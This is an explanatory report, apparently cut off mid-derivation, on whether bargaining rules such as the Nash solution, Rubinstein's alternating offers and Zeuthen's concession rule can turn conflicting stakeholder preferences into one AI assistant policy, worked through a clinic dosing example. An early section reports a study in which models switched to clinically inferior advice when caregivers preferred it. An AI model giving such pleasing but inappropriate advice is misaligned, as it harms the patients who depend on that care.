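# Can bargaining with concessions merge conflicting stakeholder preferences into one policy for an AI assistant?

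## The problem: several stakeholders, one reply

In bargaining, parties who want different things, but would all lose by failing to agree, exchange offers until they settle on one outcome or break off. Economists study it in wage talks, trade between nations and the sale of goods. A newer proposal applies it to AI assistants, which are conversational programs based on large language models. One assistant often serves several groups that do not always want the same behaviour from it. Under the proposal, the groups, or programs speaking for them, make offers and concessions until they agree, and the agreement becomes the assistant's policy. The open question is whether such an agreement reflects the parties' interests or features of the procedure, such as who spoke first.

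In this report, a stakeholder is any person or group with preferences about how the assistant should behave, including people who don't use it. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested models on veterinary, pediatric and older-adult care, where the person typing is usually not the patient. They held the medical facts fixed and varied the caregiver's stated preference. When the caregiver preferred clinically inferior care, the models switched from appropriate to inappropriate advice substantially more often.

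Part of the problem comes from training. Developers commonly tune a model on human ratings of its replies, and they typically combine those ratings into a single reward number that doesn't record who wanted what. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that this kind of training gives a model no rule for arbitrating between users. They gave 26 models instructions from several people at once, and nearly all the models followed instructions less accurately when the people disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3, the best model overall, fell from 94.2% to 91.2%. These tests had a correct answer because the researchers ranked the users in advance (a chief executive's order beat an engineer's). They left for future work the case where nobody outranks anybody and the preferences themselves have to be weighed. A review of the field,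 *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), found no mechanism shown to reliably turn several people's preferences into a final plan that is both feasible and equitable.

An assistant can give each group its own reply when the groups differ only over tone or reading level. It can't do this for a shared request, where it must respond in one way although stakeholders want different responses, usually because a reply to one person has consequences for another. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes the AI system, for a fixed request, as a social choice function, a rule that turns everyone's stated preferences into one outcome, much as an election turns votes into a winner. The system has such a rule even if its developer never thinks about it. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*,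 LaCroix (2026) observes that standard deployment rewards a single coherent pattern of responses, which tends to smooth over disagreements. LaCroix proposes treating alignment as a negotiation among people whose values conflict.

The parties can negotiate a behaviour policy, a rule for how the assistant responds to each kind of request, since they can't negotiate over every message.

### A clinic, its patients and its pharmacists

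Suppose patients and pharmacists share a clinic's assistant and disagree about how much dosing detail it should give. The level of detail, x, runs from 0, where the assistant gives no figures and sends the patient to the pharmacy counter, to 1, where it gives full doses, intervals and adjustments. Patients want x high and pharmacists want it low. If they never agree, the clinic withdraws the assistant.

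The quarrel is invented but plausible. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, patients rated the chatbot's answers 0.70 points higher on a seven-point scale than text from hospital websites, and praised the more detailed explanations. A review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found that patients often appreciated extra detail, while physicians in one reviewed study rated a small number of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful. The pharmacists' worry appears in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, which warns that chatbots should not replace pharmacist consultations, since errors in adjusting doses to an older patient's kidney function can directly harm the patient.

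The closest thing to a head-to-head comparison comes from stroke care. *Information leaflets vs artificial intelligence* (Tvrda, Burton and colleagues, 2026) showed 60 people unlabelled pairs of answers to common questions, one from a charity's website and one from ChatGPT-4o. Clinicians preferred the AI text in 34% of cases, stroke survivors (a group that included three caregivers) in 49% and researchers in 54%. This is evidence that professionals and patients judge the same reply differently, but only weak evidence about dosing, because the texts differed in much more than their level of detail. The survivors also wanted fuller explanations on some topics and short answers on others, so real patients are not all at x = 1.

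This report expresses the policy as a number, the level of detail x, because a policy written in prose can hide the conflict between the parties. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents, each speaking for a simulated person, drafted rules for governing groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest round the set-up allowed, because the agents already agreed. To get persistent disagreement, the researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another. Choosing a single x forces a similar trade-off between the parties.

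### Utility, fallback and efficiency

Utility is a number for how much a party values an outcome. Let the patients' utility be x and the pharmacists' be √(1−x). The square root makes the pharmacists' utility fall faster as x rises. It falls by about 0.29 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and by the remaining 0.71 as x goes from 0.5 to 1.

These utilities represent which gambles each party would accept, an interpretation that John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) took from von Neumann and Morgenstern. For the pharmacists, a coin toss between x = 0 and x = 1 has a utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. They get the same utility from x = 0.75 for certain, so they would be indifferent between the two. The patients would swap the same coin toss for x = 0.5. The method does not put the two parties' utilities on a common scale. If all the pharmacists' utilities were multiplied by ten, they would still accept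 and refuse the same gambles. So a utility of 0.6 for patients and 0.5 for pharmacists does not mean that the patients are better off.

The set of possible agreements contains every pair of utilities the parties could reach together. Here it consists of the curve of points (x, √(1−x)). Allowing coin tosses and withdrawal adds every point between the curve and the axes.

The fallback, or disagreement point, is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Here the fallback is withdrawing the assistant, which gives both groups 0. This is a substantive assumption, since it makes full detail for the pharmacists, and no detail for the patients, exactly as bad as having no assistant. Garrido-Merchán (2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*) notes that designers of learning systems have to specify a fallback for each party but usually leave it implicit.

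An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change would improve it for one party without making another worse off. Withdrawal is inefficient, because any setting strictly between 0 and 1 is better for both groups. Tossing a coin between the extremes is also inefficient, because it gives each side 0.5 on average, while x = 0.6 gives the patients 0.6 and the pharmacists 0.63. But every fixed setting of x is efficient, since any move along the range helps one side and hurts the other. Efficiency is therefore a reason for the clinic to reach a deal, but it doesn't determine which deal to choose.

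### The Nash solution

Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. With both fallbacks at 0, the clinic should maximise x√(1−x).

| Detail x | Patients' utility | Pharmacists' utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.866 | 0.217 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.354 |
| 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.385 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.447 | 0.358 |
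| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.316 | 0.285 |

The product of the two utilities peaks at the same x as its square, x²(1−x). The slope of the square is 2x − 3x², which is zero at x = 2/3. At x = 0.5, a small increase in detail raises the patients' utility by twice the percentage by which it lowers the pharmacists', so the product grows. At x = 2/3 the two percentages are equal, and the product stops growing. Garrido-Merchán gets the same answer for dividing a pie between two parties with these utilities.

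The case for multiplying rather than, say, adding rests on axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable solution should meet. Osborne (2018) lists four in the lecture notes *ECO2030*.

- *Efficiency.* The parties do not settle on an outcome when another would be better for both. Nash's reason is that each wants as much as possible from the final bargain.
- *Symmetry.* If the possible agreements and fallbacks look the same from both sides, both get the same utility. Nash read this as equal bargaining skill. It also means that the two groups count equally, whatever their headcounts.
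- *Scale invariance.* Rewriting a party's utilities in other units does not change the agreement.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If some options disappear but the agreed one remains, the agreement stands.

Nash proved that only the product rule satisfies all four conditions, and the clinic example shows why. Multiplying the patients' utility by 1.5 and the pharmacists' by √3 turns the outcome at x = 2/3 into the point (1, 1). By scale invariance, this doesn't change which agreement is chosen. In the new units, no possible agreement gives the two parties a total above 2, so the possible agreements fit inside a larger, symmetric set whose outer edge is the line where the total equals 2. In that larger set, symmetry and efficiency require the answer to be (1, 1). By independence, removing the added options doesn't change the answer, and converting back to the old units gives x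 = 2/3.

Independence is the axiom people dispute most readily. Suppose a regulator forbids any x above 0.9. The parties wouldn't have agreed on a value that high anyway, so the Nash solution stays at 2/3. But one could argue that the ban weakens the patients' claim by lowering the best outcome they could hope for. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the best it could have hoped for. In the clinic, that means x = 0.618 before the ban and about 0.582 after it. Neither answer is a mistake, but choosing a formula means choosing its axioms.

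### A formula and a procedure

The Nash solution is calculated from both parties' utilities without any exchange of offers, and someone has to supply those utilities. Nash assumed that the bargainers were highly rational, equally skilled, and fully aware of each other's preferences. A clinic does not have that knowledge readily available.

A procedure of offers requires less of the organiser. Each party only has to judge whether the current offer is good enough, and a concession is a new offer that is better for the other party than one's previous offer. But the procedure also has rules about who proposes, who may refuse and what a party loses by refusing, and these can affect the outcome. Osborne notes that the game of alternating offers, in which parties take turns to propose, assumes a specific procedure, while Nash's model does not. The two lead to the same outcome under some conditions,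 but agreement between the parties is not enough to show that a procedure has reached the outcome Nash's model gives.

Two tests help show whether an agreement reflects the parties' interests or the order in which they bargained. The order test swaps who offers or concedes first and keeps everything else fixed, which should leave the agreement unchanged. The interest test changes what one party wants and keeps the procedure fixed. The agreement should then move toward what that party now wants.

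The Nash solution passes the order test trivially because it has no order to swap. For the interest test, we can change the pharmacists' utility to 1−x, so that each step towards more detail lowers it by the same amount. They now mind moderate detail more than before, and the agreed level drops from 2/3 to 1/2, where the new product x(1−x) peaks. Doubling their old utility to 2√(1−x) correctly leaves the answer at 2/3, because this changes only the units, not what they want. The interest test therefore has to change a stakeholder's preferences.

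Under both utilities the pharmacists always prefer less detail, so they rank the settings identically and differ only in their attitude to gambles. With the square root they are risk averse, preferring a certain x = 0.5 to a coin toss between the extremes, while with 1−x they are indifferent between the two. Garrido-Merchán concludes that the Nash solution gives a risk-averse party a smaller share. Defenders can answer that choices between gambles are the theory's only measure of strength of preference. Still, a clinic might not want its pharmacists to get a smaller share because they are cautious.

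A procedure can pass or fail each test separately. A mediator who always announces x = 1/2 passes the order test but fails the interest test. One who computes the Nash solution and then shifts it by 0.05 towards whoever spoke first fails the order test but passes the interest test. A procedure fails both if the first speaker makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and the other side accepts anything no worse than its fallback. The result is then x = 1 or x = 0, depending on who speaks first, and replacing √(1−x) with 1−x changes neither result.

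Actual systems tend to fall somewhere in between. Anthis and colleagues ran a version of their budget task with 6,000 discussions, each among five agents built on Gemini models. They scored how closely the final budget matched what each simulated person had wanted, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match. People with an agent in the discussion averaged 74.99, and the same people averaged 68.77 against the budgets of groups they had no part in, so their interests affected the result by about six points. Speaking order also mattered, with the score rising from 73.94 for people whose agent spoke first in each round to 75.69 for those whose agent spoke fifth. The agents argued and a separate AI model drafted the budget, so the agents made no formal offers. The six-point difference comes from comparing groups with and without a given person, which is a less strict test than changing one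 person's wishes and running the discussion again.

Agents instructed to be less cooperative also got higher scores for the people they represented. Each step down a ten-point scale of cooperativeness raised a person's score by 0.34 points. The difference across the whole scale was about three points, which is more than an agent gained by speaking last instead of first. A procedure could pass both tests and still reward stubbornness, because how stubbornly an agent argues is separate from when it speaks and what its person wants.

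## Alternating offers between two parties

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) introduced the standard model of alternating offers. Two players have to divide a pie of size 1. In the first round, player 1 proposes a division, and player 2 accepts or refuses. If player 2 accepts, the game ends. If not, player 2 proposes in the second round and player 1 answers. The players can keep alternating without limit, and neither is bound by earlier offers. If they never agree, both get nothing.

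Delay has to make a deal worth less, or neither player would have a reason to settle now instead of later. In the main version of the game, each refusal multiplies the value of any later deal by a continuation factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, half the pie is worth 0.5 in the first round, 0.45 in the second and 0.405 in the third.

### Solving the game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Ray (2006) explains in *Binding Agreements I*, a set of lecture notes, that any division of the pie can be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, so the concept rules out almost nothing. Suppose both players always propose 0.2 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2, and refuse anything worse for themselves. Player 1 can't do better against an opponent who never takes less than 0.8. But player 2 wouldn't carry out that threat. If player 1 offered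 0.75, player 2 could refuse and get 0.8 in the next round, but that is worth only 0.72 today when δ = 0.9, so player 2 would take the 0.75.

Rubinstein therefore looked for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which nobody gains by deviating at any point in the game, including points that the players never actually reach. This excludes empty threats. Let a be the share player 1 gets when player 1 proposes, and b the share player 1 gets when player 2 proposes. A proposer has no reason to offer more than the other side needs in order to accept, so each offer leaves the responder exactly indifferent between accepting and refusing:

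- 1 − a = δ(1 − b), since player 2 could refuse and propose in the next round;
- b = δa, since player 1 could do the same.

Substituting the second condition into the first gives 1 − a = δ − δ²a, so a = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ²) = 1/(1 + δ). The first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) and the other player gets δ/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.5 the split is two thirds to one third, and at δ = 0.9 it is about 0.526 to 0.474.

No other subgame perfect equilibrium exists. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let M be the most, and m the least, that a proposer could get in any equilibrium. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and can get at most M, worth δM today, so the current proposer can always secure 1 − δM, and therefore m ≥ 1 − δM. A responder also never accepts less than δm, so M ≤ 1 − δm. Substituting the second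 inequality into the first gives m ≥ 1 − δ(1 − δm), which simplifies to m ≥ 1/(1 + δ). The same steps give M ≤ 1/(1 + δ). Since m cannot exceed M, both equal 1/(1 + δ).

Player 2 accepts the first offer in this equilibrium, so neither player makes a concession. The later rounds affect the outcome only because both players can foresee what would happen in them.

### The clinic example

In the clinic, patients have utility x and pharmacists √(1−x), and both get 0 without a deal. Let p be the detail that patients propose and q the detail that pharmacists propose. The two indifference conditions become

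- √(1−p) = δ√(1−q) for the pharmacists;
- q = δp for the patients.

Squaring the first equation and substituting the second gives 1 − p = δ²(1 − δp), so p = (1 − δ²)/(1 − δ³). The agreed detail is p if patients offer first and δp if pharmacists do. The table also shows the results when the pharmacists' utility is 1 − x, the same change of preferences used in the interest test for the Nash solution.

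| δ | √(1−x), patients first | √(1−x), pharmacists first | 1−x, patients first | 1−x, pharmacists first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.429 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.701 | 0.631 | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| 0.99 | 0.670 | 0.663 | 0.503 | 0.497 |

The procedure fails the order test at every δ below 1, but δ affects whether the resulting policy mostly reflects the order of speaking or the parties' interests. At δ = 0.5, swapping the first speaker moves the agreed detail by 0.43, while changing what the pharmacists want moves it by at most 0.19. At δ = 0.99, swapping the first speaker moves it by less than 0.01, while changing what the pharmacists want moves it by about 0.17.

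A real system would also need a cap on the number of rounds, which creates a second effect of proposal order. The party that proposes in the last round can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and both sides reason backwards from that offer. Suppose δ = 0.9 and patients go first. With one round, they get x = 1. With two rounds, the pharmacists propose last and could insist on x = 0, so they accept nothing above x = 0.19 in the first round. With three rounds, the result rises to x = 0.919. These swings shrink slowly as the cap rises, and x is still 0.671 with 20 rounds and 0.714 with 21. Rubinstein's solution is the limit of these capped games as the cap grows, so a designer who wants it has to set a high cap or end the talks at random.

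### When refusing costs almost nothing

As δ approaches 1, both parties' offers approach the Nash solution, which in the clinic is x = 2/3. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) established the general result in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*. It follows from the two indifference conditions. Going from the pharmacists' proposal to the patients' proposal multiplies the patients' utility by 1/δ and the pharmacists' utility by δ, so the product of the two utilities stays the same. At δ = 0.9, this product is 0.383 at both x = 0.701 and x = 0.631. The product rises until x = 2/3 and falls afterwards, so two different proposals with the same product must lie on either side of 2/3. As δ approaches 1, the proposals move together, so both must approach 2/3.

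The same paper models two reasons a party might avoid refusing an offer. In one model the parties dislike delay. In the other they don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a risk that the talks collapse, so a 1% risk gives δ = 0.99. Both models lead to a Nash solution, but the utilities in the product differ. With a risk of collapse, they must describe the parties' attitudes to gambles. With delay, they must describe how each party weighs a better deal against a longer wait. The clinic's utilities come from gambles, so the 2/3 belongs to the model with a risk of collapse. Software could implement that model literally by ending the talks and withdrawing the assistant with probability 1 − δ after each refusal.

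Short rounds also make the rules more plausible. A party that has just refused an offer would normally want to reply immediately, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that a compulsory wait needs some explanation if it is long but hardly any if it is negligible.

### Unequal patience

So far both players have had the same δ. If player 1 has factor δ₁, player 2 has δ₂, and player 1 makes the first offer, player 1's share is (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). A more patient player gets more because they lose less by refusing an offer, so the opponent has to offer them more.

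This advantage remains even when refusing an offer loses each party little value. Suppose patients have a factor of 0.98 and pharmacists 0.99, perhaps because the patients have no assistant until the talks end while the pharmacists carry on as before. The agreed detail is then 0.504 if patients go first and 0.494 if pharmacists do. The procedure nearly passes the order test, yet the result is far below the 0.67 that equal factors would give. As the rounds get shorter, the result comes to depend on the ratio of the rates at which the two parties lose value. If patients lose value twice as fast, the detail tends to 1/2.

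Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe the limit as a weighted Nash solution, in which each party's utility enters the product raised to a power that is larger for the more patient party. Unequal patience therefore has the same effect as deciding to count one group more heavily than the other. It is hard to see why a clinic would want that here. The patients lose influence over the policy because they need the assistant sooner, even though their urgency has nothing to do with how much dosing detail they want.

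A shared risk of collapse partly corrects for unequal patience. When the parties discount the future and talks can also collapse by chance, each party's weight is 1/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which talks collapse and ρ is that party's discount rate. If λ is much larger than both ρ's, the weights are nearly equal. If patients still discount twice as fast as pharmacists, but talks collapse at ten times the patients' discount rate, the agreed detail in the limit is 0.656, almost back to 2/3. The risk of collapse after any single refusal can still be tiny if the rounds are short enough.

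### Fixed costs and commitments

The smooth result above depends on the kind of loss the parties take when an offer is refused. Suppose each party loses a fixed amount with every refusal, such as an hour of a negotiator's time, and the deal itself doesn't shrink. Rubinstein showed that if player 1 goes first and loses less per round (c₁) than player 2 does (c₂), player 1 gets the whole pie. If c₁ is higher, player 1 gets only c₂.

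To see why, let the pharmacists' utility be 1−x, so that the two groups are dividing a fixed total. To win the pharmacists' agreement, the patients must offer them what they could get next round, minus what they would lose by waiting a round. The pharmacists, in turn, must offer the patients what they could get in the round after that, minus what the patients would lose by waiting a round. Looking two rounds ahead therefore shifts the division towards the group that loses less per round, by the difference between the two groups' losses. With no last round, the groups can repeat this reasoning until the one that loses more per round has almost nothing left.

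Even small costs have this effect. If a round costs pharmacists 0.01 and patients 0.02, the agreed detail is 0 when pharmacists go first and 0.01 when patients do. If the costs are reversed, it is 0.99 or 1. Changing who goes first therefore moves the policy by only 0.01, while swapping the costs moves it from one extreme to the other. With the original utility √(1−x), the outcome is slightly less extreme, and the detail settles near 0.94 when a round costs patients 0.01 and pharmacists 0.02. When costs are equal in the pie version, Rubinstein's game has many equilibria, and if the costs are small, some of them involve refused offers and wasted rounds.

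Commitments can reverse the advantage of going first. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both players publicly commit, before each round, to a minimum share they will accept in that round. Committing slightly reduces a player's payoff, and a higher minimum reduces it more. As this reduction goes to zero and the number of possible rounds grows, the first proposer gets δ/(1 + δ) and the responder gets 1/(1 + δ), the reverse of Rubinstein's split.

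A commitment helps the responder but not the proposer, who can already make any offer the responder would accept. The responder can commit to accepting no less than the largest share the proposer would concede rather than wait for the next round, and so takes all the gain from agreeing now. If there is only one round, the responder gets the entire pie, whereas without commitments the proposer would get it all. In the clinic example, similar reasoning with δ = 0.9 gives 0.631 when patients go first and 0.701 when pharmacists do.

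This matters for programs that speak for stakeholders, because Miettinen and Perea give delegated bargaining as a natural setting for short-lived commitments. Before each round, a group tells its delegate which offers to accept, and if the round fails, the group issues new instructions. But the reversal requires commitment costs below 1 − δ per unit of share, which is only 0.01 at δ = 0.99. And as δ approaches 1, refusing an offer loses a party less and δ/(1 + δ) approaches one half, so the second mover's advantage disappears just as the first mover's does.

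Longer-lasting commitments do more damage. Miettinen and Perea contrast their result with work by Tore Ellingsen and Miettinen, in which commitments can survive a failed round. In that work, both players try to commit, their positions clash, and they agree late. In the extreme case, which John Nash studied in 1953, both sides simultaneously make one final demand and get their fallbacks if the demands are incompatible. Every efficient agreement is an equilibrium of this game, so the parties in the clinic could end up at any x. Nash got a single answer by assuming that the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. As that uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria in which they might agree tend to the Nash solution.

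### Is the procedure redundant?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still see no reason for the clinic to hold talks. When people bargain, δ reflects real pressures, such as lost wages or the risk that a buyer will walk away. Programs bargaining for patients and pharmacists lose nothing by waiting unless the designer specifies a loss, so δ is a setting in the software. Rubinstein's solution also assumes that each side knows both utilities and can solve the two equations. Anyone who can do that can maximise x√(1−x) directly and get 2/3, a result that doesn't depend on who makes the first offer.

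The point about δ is the weaker half of this objection. If the designer imposes the same small risk of collapse on both sides, the exact value hardly matters, since every δ from 0.99 upwards gives a level of detail between 0.663 and 0.670. Using one risk for both groups is still a value judgement, but Nash's symmetry axiom already contains it, so a designer who used the formula would make it too. The designer could abuse the procedure by setting a different δ for each group, which would weight the result without this being obvious. A clinic could guard against that by publishing the settings.

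The point about computing the solution directly is harder to answer. Nash saw the formula and the procedure as complementary. The axioms are abstract, and a game in which self-interested parties reach the same agreement gives a separate reason to take the formula seriously. The game also shows which utilities and which fallback belong in the formula. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein defend this programme, which gives economists a good reason to study the game but doesn't give the clinic a reason to play it. They also write that their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. A clinic choosing a policy for its patients and pharmacists is in much the same position as that arbiter.

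The more practical reply, and the best case for bargaining, is that the organiser of a procedure of offers doesn't need to know anyone's utilities. The convergence result doesn't support this reply, because the parties need to know each other's utilities to make the equilibrium offers. Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences*, studied a game in which player 2 is one of two types and player 1 doesn't know which. The outcome depends on player 1's initial beliefs about player 2. Two groups with identical interests could therefore get different policies because their opponents had different guesses about them.

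If both sides know everything, the sceptic is right and the clinic can use the formula. Otherwise, bargaining might still produce a sensible agreement, but the theorem is no evidence that it will, so that would have to be tested.

### What people do in the laboratory

People who make the first offer gain an advantage, though usually a smaller one than Rubinstein's model predicts. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) had 348 students bargain over $50 by alternating offers. After each refusal, there was a 25% chance that the game would end with nothing for either side. For two equally patient players who cared only about expected money, that risk alone would give the first proposer 57%. First proposers asked for 53% on average, and about half of them proposed an equal split. About three quarters of first offers were accepted, whereas the theory predicts that all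 of them would be.

Kim and colleagues also made some players more patient than others by having each refusal delay one player's payment by a week and the other's by a month. The players with the shorter delay asked for more, as the theory predicts, but the difference in average demands stayed below 3.5% of the money. When the researchers postponed everyone's payment by a further week, the difference was no longer statistically significant in the main comparison.

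*Gaming with Fairness*, Zwick and Mak's survey of such experiments, describes a 1990 study in which the model did much worse. The experimenters shrank the pie at a different rate for each player, so the model predicted that the first mover would receive 91%, 60% or 18%, depending on the condition. Average final offers ranked in the opposite order, and a simple rule that both players receive equal money fitted the results well.

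Fixed costs gave a very different result. In a companion experiment, pairs divided 30 shekels while one player paid 0.1 shekels per round and the other paid 2.5. With experience, the players with the lower cost got roughly what the theory predicts, which is nearly everything. Zwick and Mak suggest that the results differ because of what the weaker player can achieve by refusing offers. Repeated refusal makes earnings equal when the pie shrinks, because it drives both players' earnings towards zero, but it widens the gap when costs are fixed.

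Another experiment they review, by Eythan Weg and Zwick, supports this reading. Pairs divided $20, with one player losing $0.10 per round and the other $2.00. In some games a player could quit, and then neither got any of the $20. In theory this option shouldn't matter, because quitting is an empty threat. Without the option, by the third game, the player with the lower cost got at least 80% of the money in 59% of games when going first and in 28% when going second. With the option, those figures were 0% and 11%, although players quit in only 4 of 108 games. A clinic whose groups can walk out might therefore see much less lopsided agreements than the theory of fixed costs implies.

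Zwick and Mak propose that people tend to accept an advantage that comes from a party's own situation, such as low costs or a good alternative, and to resist one that comes from the rules, such as the right to speak first. This is a conjecture, and the shrinking-pie results show that people don't always accept advantages that come from a party's situation. If the conjecture holds, human bargainers would weaken some of the order effects in the model. Experience also changes behaviour. Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson, in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome.

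Other rules also affect the outcome. In Leng's (2023) *A Rubinstein bargaining experiment in continuous time*, either player could make an offer at any moment, but then had to wait a set time before making another offer or accepting one. A longer wait raised a player's share, apparently because it works like a commitment. Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel, in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, found that people do not simply split the pie equally in two-round games.

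Most everyday negotiation has no fixed turns or announced costs. In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025) pooled 90 studies with 16,334 participants and found that first movers did better by 0.42 standard deviations on average. The size of the first offer correlated strongly with the value of the final agreement (r = 0.62). Ambitious first offers also led to more failed negotiations and left recipients less satisfied. All these effects were smaller when the parties negotiated over several issues.

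Petrowsky and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of moving first to anchoring, in which the first number someone hears pulls later estimates towards it. In Rubinstein's model, by contrast, the first mover gains because refusing an offer delays agreement, and a later agreement is worth less. Setting δ close to 1 removes the first mover's advantage in the model but gives no reason to expect anchoring to disappear. With human negotiators, a clinic would do better to choose the first speaker at random, or to run the talks in both orders and compare the results. Letting the parties decide who starts could introduce another bias, since Gangadharan and colleagues (2024) found women more reluctant than men to make the first move in a bargaining game where moving first was an advantage.

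## Rules for who concedes, and by how much

In Rubinstein's model the responder accepts the first offer, so nobody makes a concession. The monotonic concession protocol formalizes negotiation as most people picture it, where each side opens with a demand that suits itself and both give ground until they meet. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, describes the two-party form. In each round, both parties simultaneously propose an agreement from a finite list. After the first round, each party either repeats its previous proposal or concedes by making one the other party likes better. They reach agreement as soon as one party's proposal is at least as good for the other party as that party's own proposal. If this is true of both proposals, a coin flip decides between them. If neither party concedes in a round, the talks fail and both get their fallbacks.

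The talks must end, because the list is finite and each concession moves a party's offer up the other side's ranking. But these rules leave open who should concede and by how much. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, compare a protocol to the rules of chess and a strategy to the way a player picks the next move. The strategy mostly determines whether the result follows the parties' interests.

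### One step per turn

Suppose the clinic allows only four levels of detail. The pharmacists' utility is √(1−x) or, for the interest test, 1−x.

| Detail x | Patients, x | Pharmacists, √(1−x) | Product | Pharmacists, 1−x | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.816 | 0.272 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.385 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

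The simplest strategy is for the parties to take turns and concede one setting each time. Patients open at 1 and pharmacists at 0.

| Turn | If patients concede first | If pharmacists concede first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patients move to 2/3 | Pharmacists move to 1/3 |
| 2 | Pharmacists move to 1/3 | Patients move to 2/3 |
| 3 | Patients move to 1/3: agreed | Pharmacists move to 2/3: agreed |

The opening offers are three steps apart, so whoever starts has to take two of them. The utilities don't affect the result, which is the same with √(1−x) as with 1−x. The strategy therefore fails both the order test and the interest test.

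A different list of settings can hide one part of this problem, the effect of who concedes first. With five settings (0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1), the opening offers are four steps apart, so each side concedes two steps and they meet at 1/2 whoever starts. On a very fine scale, the order of concessions moves the result by at most one step. But the result stays at about 1/2 however much the pharmacists mind moderate detail.

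### Zeuthen's rule

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930 that the party less willing to risk a breakdown should concede. To measure this willingness, divide what a party would lose by accepting the other side's offer by what it would lose if the talks failed. With fallbacks of 0, party i's value is

Zᵢ = (uᵢ(own offer) − uᵢ(other's offer)) / uᵢ(own offer)

and a party whose own offer is worth nothing to it gets a Z of 1. The party with the lower Z concedes, just far enough to make the other side's Z the lower one. If the values are equal, both concede.

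Here is every round in the clinic when the pharmacists' utility is √(1−x), first with simultaneous offers and then with a turn order that breaks the tie at the start.

| Version | Round | Patients' offer | Pharmacists' offer | Patients' Z | Pharmacists' Z | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Both |
| | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.29 | Pharmacists |
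| | 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | | | Agreed |
| Patients first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Patients, by turn order |
| | 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.42 | Pharmacists |
| | 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | | | Agreed |
| Pharmacists first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Pharmacists, by turn order |
| | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | Patients |
| | 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.29 | Pharmacists |
| | 4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | | | Agreed |

When the offers stand at 2/3 and 1/3, patients would lose half their utility by giving in and pharmacists only 29% of theirs, so the pharmacists give in. In the version where patients concede first, the pharmacists jump straight from 0 to 2/3, because at 1/3 their Z would still be lower than the patients'. All three versions end at 2/3, the setting with the largest product.

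### Why the rule reaches the largest product

Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, gave Zeuthen's rule a foundation. Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, credits Harsanyi with restating the theory in modern utility terms and showing that it leads to the same outcome as Nash's theory. Endriss (2006), in the lecture slides *Multiagent Systems*, sets out the rule's steps.

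Suppose patients hold to their offer, and pharmacists will never accept it with probability p. Holding out is worth (1 − p) times the patients' utility from their own offer, while accepting gives them their utility from the pharmacists' offer for certain. Holding out is therefore better only when p is below the patients' Z. So Z is the largest risk of breakdown that a party would tolerate to avoid giving in.

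Each side's risk depends on what the other will do, so Harsanyi added assumptions to settle who concedes. He assumed that both parties follow the same strategy, that each correctly estimates the chance of the other refusing, and that having more to lose by conceding never makes a party less likely to refuse. If both parties also maximise expected utility, the one with the lower Z concedes.

The link to Nash is a few lines of algebra. Call the patients' offer a and the pharmacists' offer b, and write u for the patients' utility and v for the pharmacists'. Patients concede when their Z is no higher:

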